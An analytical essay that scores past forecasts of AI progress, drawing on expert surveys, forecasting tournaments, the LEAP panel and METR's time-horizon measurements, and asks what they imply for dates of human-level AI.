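Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to expect human-level AI in about thirty years. A forecast of thirty years suggests that a problem is hard but not hopeless, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Alexander thinks survey respondents may do something similar with smaller problems, sensing how hard a task is and giving the number of years they usually associate with that difficulty.

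Suppose researchers tend to say that a moderately hard task is six years away, whenever they are asked. They will predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI succeeds in 2023, the first prediction will be off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same method. The survey format makes this habit plausible, since the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire took about 15 minutes in all and asked for "current best guesses".

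Alexander tested the idea by comparing the dates from the two surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would stay the same if respondents had a particular year in mind, and move six years later if they always said an advance was the same number of years away. The median shift was three years. At that rate, a forecast wait of ten years will take twenty years to shrink to zero.

Many of the median answers that Alexander lists are round numbers. In 2016, the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Eight milestones went from ten years to five, so their predicted dates slipped by only one year. But all nine milestones that were predicted to be three to six years away in 2016 were still predicted to be two to five years away in 2022.

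This supports Alexander's idea for tasks that researchers think are close. None of the 32 median predictions in 2022 was less than two years, although AI had already done three of the tasks and was about to do several more. For tasks that seemed further off, many respondents halved their answer, so they took some account of the years that had passed. They still gave round numbers, which partly explains the low correlation. Half of all milestones have the same predicted date, so the dates contain little information about which will come first.

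Platt's law does not fit the surveys' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If respondents always put HLMI the same number of years away, the date should have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in the 2022 survey, but it moved to 2060. Researchers seem to have had a rough year or period in mind, perhaps because they had heard others mention it. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* found that surveys before 2016 had also tended to agree on a period, 2040 to 2050.

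The 2022 respondents may also have simply underestimated how quickly language models would improve. Most of the milestones reached in 2022 and 2023 involved answering questions or writing text, and language models achieved them together, so that one mistake would have made a researcher wrong about all of them. Nine milestones reached early are therefore much weaker evidence of a general bias than nine independent mistakes would be.

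### The same milestones in December 2026

AI has reached several more milestones since Alexander scored the surveys, including the two that respondents in 2016 thought were furthest away.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Reached, probably by 2024 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Reached in 2025 |
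| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Reached in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Probably not yet |
| Assemble any Lego set with an ordinary robot | 2026 | 2027 | Probably not yet |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. The best student had scored 90.

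The full wording of the theorem milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to think of the theorems itself. The proofs of 2026 easily meet the quality standard. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. OpenAI had also released hundreds of other AI-generated results in early October, which seems enough to meet the "routinely" requirement.

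It is less clear whether AI meets the rest of the wording. People posed the most famous of these problems long ago, and people sometimes guide the AI's work. Radar Digital (December 2026), in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents behind that proof. But the survey question was whether a leading laboratory could meet the standard within a year if it tried, and by late 2026 it would be hard to argue that no leading laboratory could.

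The median respondent in 2016 therefore expected the milestone to take 50 years, and it took about ten. In 2022 the median expectation was 15 years, and it took four. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey expected 22 years, and it took three. The 22-year figure comes from averaged probabilities, so it does not show that researchers became more pessimistic between 2022 and 2023. But their estimate was still about seven times too long, even though they had seen GPT-4.

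Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a harder milestone, solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem without further human input, to take 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so AI has at least come close to the milestone. Whether AI has met it depends on how much people contributed to the proof. Experts were divided even a year before the proof appeared. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI a chance of about 81% or more of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

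Respondents in 2023 also put some milestones in the wrong order. They thought that a robot would be able to wire a new house in 17 years, before AI could write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference (19 years) or prove theorems fit for top journals (22 years). AI has now proved such theorems and does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but no robot can wire a new house. Many respondents also expected jobs like their own to be among the last that could be automated. When AI Impacts asked them to name such an occupation, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers.

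The errors therefore depend on the kind of task. Researchers' dates were far too late for mathematics and for much of what AI does with language, but too early for laundry, at least in 2016. Alexander found no overall bias in the 2016 survey, but errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. The same could happen with forecasts of HLMI, which requires machines to do physical work as well as mathematics. If general capability means only cognitive work, researchers' record suggests that their dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

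The game milestones are weaker evidence of progress. Large laboratories used games to test AI in 2016, but most have since moved on to language, programming and science. If no AI has beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, that may be because no well-funded laboratory has tried. The milestone could have been feasible for years under the survey's definition, so it is unfair to count it as a clear case of excessive optimism.

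Alexander warned in 2023 against correcting forecasts in only one direction. People who hear that AI forecasts are unreliable tend to conclude that AI will come later if they distrust hype, or sooner if they expect to be surprised. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive 10 to 40 years from then, with a wide margin of error on both sides. The proofs of 2026 are a good reason to move that range earlier, but they don't show how long AI will take to master the remaining physical and practical tasks.

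### Whether the answers are consistent

We can't score the surveys' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet, but we can check whether they are consistent. AI Impacts asked some researchers about HLMI, which covers every *task*, and others about full automation of labor, which covers every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for full automation should not be much later than the date for HLMI.

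| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before they dated full automation, respondents considered four specific jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and named one that machines would take over last. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgeon, may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace everybody, although the question was only about what machines could do. These differences could explain some of the gap, but if they can move the answer by 70 years or more, most respondents can't have had a firm date in mind.

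A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a settled view should give compatible answers to both. In 2023, the 50% chance came out 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the two.

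Changing the definition of human-level AI made little difference to the predicted date. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about a milder form, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should arrive well before machines that do every task better and more cheaply, which was the definition in the 2016 survey. But the new group's predicted date was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the 2016 survey. Respondents seem to have dated a general idea of human-level AI rather than the definition they were given.

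Researchers' forecasts may also depend more on where they grew up than on what they know about AI. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. By 2023, the gap between Asia and the rest of the world had fallen to 11 years.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which cut the expected wait by more than a third in little over a year. AI Impacts invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and a surprise that large can justify a revision of this size. Seen from 2026, the revision was in the right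 direction.

The same respondents did not revise their dates for individual milestones to match. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. This may be because many respondents had become more optimistic about AI in general without working out what that meant for particular tasks. Another possible explanation is that researchers had realised one kind of model might do many tasks, which would bring the last task closer without changing the dates of the easier ones much. That seems less likely, because the list included some of the hardest tasks. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth having, because governments have to act on some guess about the future.

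These comparisons are all between different groups of people. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their answers from three years earlier. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the group was settling on an answer.

Researchers newly surveyed in 2019, by contrast, gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 near-term milestones. For example, they expected a best-selling novel by AI 25 years sooner and success at the Putnam 29 years sooner. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early researchers expected the milestones and how early they expected human-level AI. They planned to check, once AI had reached more of the milestones, whether the researchers who had dated them accurately also gave different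 dates for human-level AI from the others. AI has now reached the Putnam and theorem milestones, so that comparison could begin.

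## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, scored

Researchers who answer a survey in fifteen minutes have little reason to think hard about each date, so some of their errors may come from haste. Forecasting tournaments give people weeks to answer, let them argue with each other and pay them for accuracy. They also recruit superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about geopolitics. If the survey errors come mainly from a lack of effort and forecasting skill, tournament forecasts should be much more accurate.

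In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests a year ahead. Their median forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, was 12.7%, far below the best model's score of 50.3%. The forecasts in his second round, which he scored in 2023, were considerably better, especially those from the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

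### The 2022 tournament

The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

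| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four results, as they did with the survey milestones of 2022 and 2023. If they had been independent, the probability of the combination would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

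The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. They may have done so less because they understood AI better than because they expected fast technological change in general. Domain experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, but there it made them less accurate, whereas on AI it made them more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

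Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This result covers all 38 questions, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. It doesn't show that either rule would have predicted the olympiad result, and a forecast of no change would have been far off on MATH.

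The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Those estimates are only an indirect guide to when a person expects general AI, since someone can expect it soon and think it safe. Still, the results give no grounds for dismissing either the people most worried about AI or the skeptics as bad forecasters.

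The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

In a later survey, a very different group of people forecast AI test results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers on X to predict AI's results for the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents who had worked with AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

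OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised several starting scores. The table uses the scores after o3. Its last column shows the improvement the median respondent expected divided by the improvement that occurred.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
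| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the precision was luck. On FrontierMath, the median was around 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3 and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks another company's model could have scored higher if tested.

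Several respondents forecast Cybench scores that were too low because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, since a model that breaks into computers would attract scrutiny. Some forecast SWE-bench Verified scores that were too high, reasoning that companies optimise their models for that test and that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the SWE-bench Verified score stopped near 80%.

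Revenue was the largest miss, partly because OpenAI's share of the $4.7 billion starting figure dated from August 2024. By December the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times, so even tripling the newer figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low. But respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

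Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the five AI tests combined, 81% of the valid ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, compared with 58% for revenue. At most about 150 people gave a valid range for any one question, and they may have been the more careful respondents. Still, a group of mostly junior enthusiasts had a realistic sense of how far scores could move in a year.

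### Choosing between short and long timelines

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes from these results that AI is "naively" roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, because the median respondent expected HLMI in 2030 and was about right on the tests.

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored 0.07 points better on the five tests, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on these tests is therefore no more evidence that AI is on track for HLMI by 2030 than that it is on track for a later date.

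A result favours one view over another only to the extent that people holding the two views predicted different results. Suppose people with short timelines expected a score of 45% on FrontierMath and people with long timelines expected 36%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 12 points. The actual score of 40.7% would then be only 1.01 times as likely under the short-timeline forecast as under the long-timeline one. A score of 50% would have been 1.8 times as likely, which is still weak evidence for short timelines.

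Respondents who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher scores, but people can agree completely about scores and still disagree about dates. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think test scores measure progress towards HLMI. RE-Bench scores can't settle that disagreement, because the benchmark's problems are tidy, give quick feedback and resemble only part of what AI researchers do.

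A forecaster's expected wait is roughly the distance they think remains divided by the speed they expect. Scoring yearly forecasts checks the speed estimate, at least for the abilities that current tests measure. Suppose someone in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, then learns that AI is advancing twice as fast as they assumed. If they were right about the distance and the new speed continues, the wait falls from 24 years to 12, and the expected date moves to 2038. But if they chose 2050 because they think current tests leave out most of what general capability requires, fast progress on those tests gives them little reason to change that date.

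A good forecasting record in one year does not guarantee a good one the next. Cotra finished third in the 2025 survey, but her software forecasts for 2026 soon proved too conservative. Kokotajlo, who expects AGI unusually soon, came 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey, and eighth among the 138 people who had answered before o3. The 2026 survey closed on January 25, 2026, and most of its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

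### A panel that keeps answering

Most surveys question different people each time, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has changed their mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in mid-2025 and plans to run for three years, puts new questions to the same people every month. LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly, and the 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

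Many of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date within months.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

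The experts probably did less badly than the first row suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the 33%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the problems some model could already solve. With so few problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the experts' 14%, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%.

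Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the panel began this round on April 20, the figure was 1.5 hours, so its forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the pace of earlier years. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and with that addition nearly 90% of the expected growth, counted in doublings, had already happened. One strong model can produce a jump like this, and a quiet period may follow, but that would not lower the result because the question was about the longest task achieved by the end of the year.

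The experts' answers about later years seem to assume a sharp slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so a date in 2030 implies that each doubling lasts between two and a half and three and a quarter years, instead of seven months. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. Perhaps the experts had reasons to expect a slowdown, but they may have given each question a plausible-sounding answer without checking whether the answers were consistent.

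Todd, a member of the panel, scored the panel's forecasts, including his own, in October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest readers had predicted the 40% some months before the panel was first asked, so it made a large difference who was asked, even on a narrow question about the near future.

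He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable. He also thought in percentage points, but when a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles at regular intervals rises from 2% to 32% in four steps, while someone who adds two points for each step expects 10%.

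In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over those 18 months, and the experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or GDP by the end of the period were right.

The panel also expected AI to take far longer to solve a famous mathematical problem than it reportedly did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, gives a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports that an AI solution to the problem on fluid flow appeared in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered. An early solution doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, but if the chance was the same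 each year, the panel gave only about a 6% chance of one within a year. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027. AI Impacts' survey of late 2024 had a median of about 2054 for a similar milestone.

### The panel's date for AGI

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year they expected this to happen, if it does. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor.

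The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happened.

"AGI by 2050" therefore makes the experts' forecast sound earlier than it is. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057, halfway between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all, but 2057 is the better date to compare with an unconditional one from another survey.

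Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, a quarter of a century earlier than the panel's date for AGI. HLMI is also the stricter end point, since it seems to include physical work and the panel's AGI does not, so the two groups must hold very different views. AI Digest's respondents forecast FrontierMath more accurately than the panel. But the respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the FrontierMath results only weakly support the 2030 date. They are stronger evidence against panelists who reached 2050 by assuming slow progress on tests.

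The panel can settle a question about a vote by holding one, but answering the question means forecasting opinion. Someone who thinks AGI will exist in 2040 may answer 2045 because they expect their colleagues to take five years to accept it. Forecasting opinion is a different skill from forecasting events. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, while those who were best at predicting events showed no such tendency.

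In another question about a future vote, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to pick "rapid", and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal objected that an expected share of votes is different from a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of winning the election. A panelist who thinks rapid progress is impossible could still answer 23%, expecting that many colleagues to be impressed too easily. The institute changed the wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*. This objection does not apply to the AGI question, where LEAP asked for a probability.

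The scenario descriptions caused a separate dispute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, including AI that can do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots that can load a dishwasher, and that the lack of a slower option might have led respondents to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people had told the team the slow scenario had already been achieved. Respondents could therefore disagree about whether today's AI had already passed the slow scenario or was well short of it, even before they made a forecast.

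The panel's answers about AI's importance seem somewhat inconsistent with its AGI date. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the experts gave a combined 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by 2040, which is roughly the definition of transformative AI. Their chance that most experts would agree AGI exists by 2039 works out at about 20%. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, and AI could transform the world before it can do every office job. But it would be strange if AI had become as important as agriculture and most experts still denied that it was general.

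These views changed only a little over nine months of surprising results. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected rank rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Two further rounds followed in the summer, published by the Forecasting Research Institute as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They cover what slow or rapid progress would lead to and give no newer date for AGI.

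### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

We could learn more from forecasts about the remaining distance if people with short and long timelines first agreed on which results would make them revise their dates. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which findings would change their estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research. Both groups agreed that their estimates would not change much if AI beat people on the day-long problems in RE-Bench, because many already expected it by 2027. AI had done so by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents had predicted the score almost exactly, but the forecasters METR asked considered that result uninformative.

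They thought that open-ended research projects lasting a month would be a much better test, though the results would be harder to measure. The groups interpreted some other possible evidence differently. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in METR's study would think it more likely than not that research would go three times as fast.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI this century. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would most change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups could therefore still disagree after years of accurate forecasting by both.

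AI may soon do much of this forecasting. In February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at a standard set of questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He thinks the open problem is how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. Asking how far away general AI is would be an extreme case.

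The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists by then. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute also plans to test whether people whose forecasts are accurate over five to eight years hold different long-range views from everyone else, which nobody has yet been able to check.

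## Measured scales in place of impressions

People who predict next year's test scores well can still be badly wrong about how far away general AI is, because they disagree about what the tests measure. One remedy is to build a scale meant to reach general capability, place each new model on it and extend the trend. Karnofsky doubted that experts could agree on such a scale. Researchers have since built several, but for each one someone still has to choose an end point or decide what counts as progress.

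Ordinary tests can't measure how close AI systems are to general capability because models reach the top scores too soon, as they did on MMLU. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

### How METR measures a time horizon

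Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed human working time as the unit, which has no built-in maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program scores every attempt.

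METR then fits a curve that relates each model's success to human time. If *t* is how long a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

log-odds of success = *β* log₂(*h*/*t*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. With a *β* of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours.

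The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

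Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Cotra warns against taking the second figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks left that the newest models failed, and it had often estimated how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

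METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis of the revised data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up too much of computing budgets to keep expanding as fast.

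The doubling time is the most reliable part of the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for errors in the human times, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. If METR's human times are all too long or too short by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. The check also could not rule out that METR had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

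Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper doesn't dispute the exponential trend, but nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take months.

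### Choosing the horizon that would be enough

Turning the trend into a date requires a threshold. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and general capability needs a horizon of *H*, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published in May 2026. It uses a working year of 2,000 hours and two doubling times, the original and a faster one close to the recent pace.

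| 80% horizon that would be enough | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| A 40-year career | March 2031 | November 2034 |

With the faster doubling time, raising the threshold for AGI from a one-month horizon to a whole career, a factor of 480, delays the forecast date by only three years. Someone who accepts the trend and expects AGI in 2060 therefore can't justify that date just by requiring a somewhat longer horizon.

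One can argue that no time horizon on METR's tasks would be enough to show general capability. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares AI with people who are new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over years and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

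Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap by comparing estimated METR horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecaster who switches from METR's tasks to OpenAI's real ones would add 20 months to the date at the faster pace and nearly three years at the slower one. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew between June and October much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would push the date back further.

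Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. He estimated METR horizons from a different index, which gives the best model on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's own figure in May was 3.1 hours, so his estimate implies three doublings in under four months. Some of the work at OpenAI may also be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of requests had no solution, even a perfect system could not get above 80%. Naam discusses this objection, which matters less when the required success rate is lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's data can therefore support a horizon of a few hours or of several minutes, depending on how reliable the work has to be.

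### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) at the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast that uses the time-horizon trend. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates can push a forecast's median past its most likely year.

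One method behind the scenario started with a measurable event, AI matching the best people on the research problems in RE-Bench. The forecasters then added time for AI to close several gaps between that test and real work, such as the need to handle much larger bodies of code and to work without quick feedback. Performance on the test was measured, but the forecasters had to use judgment to estimate the size of each gap.

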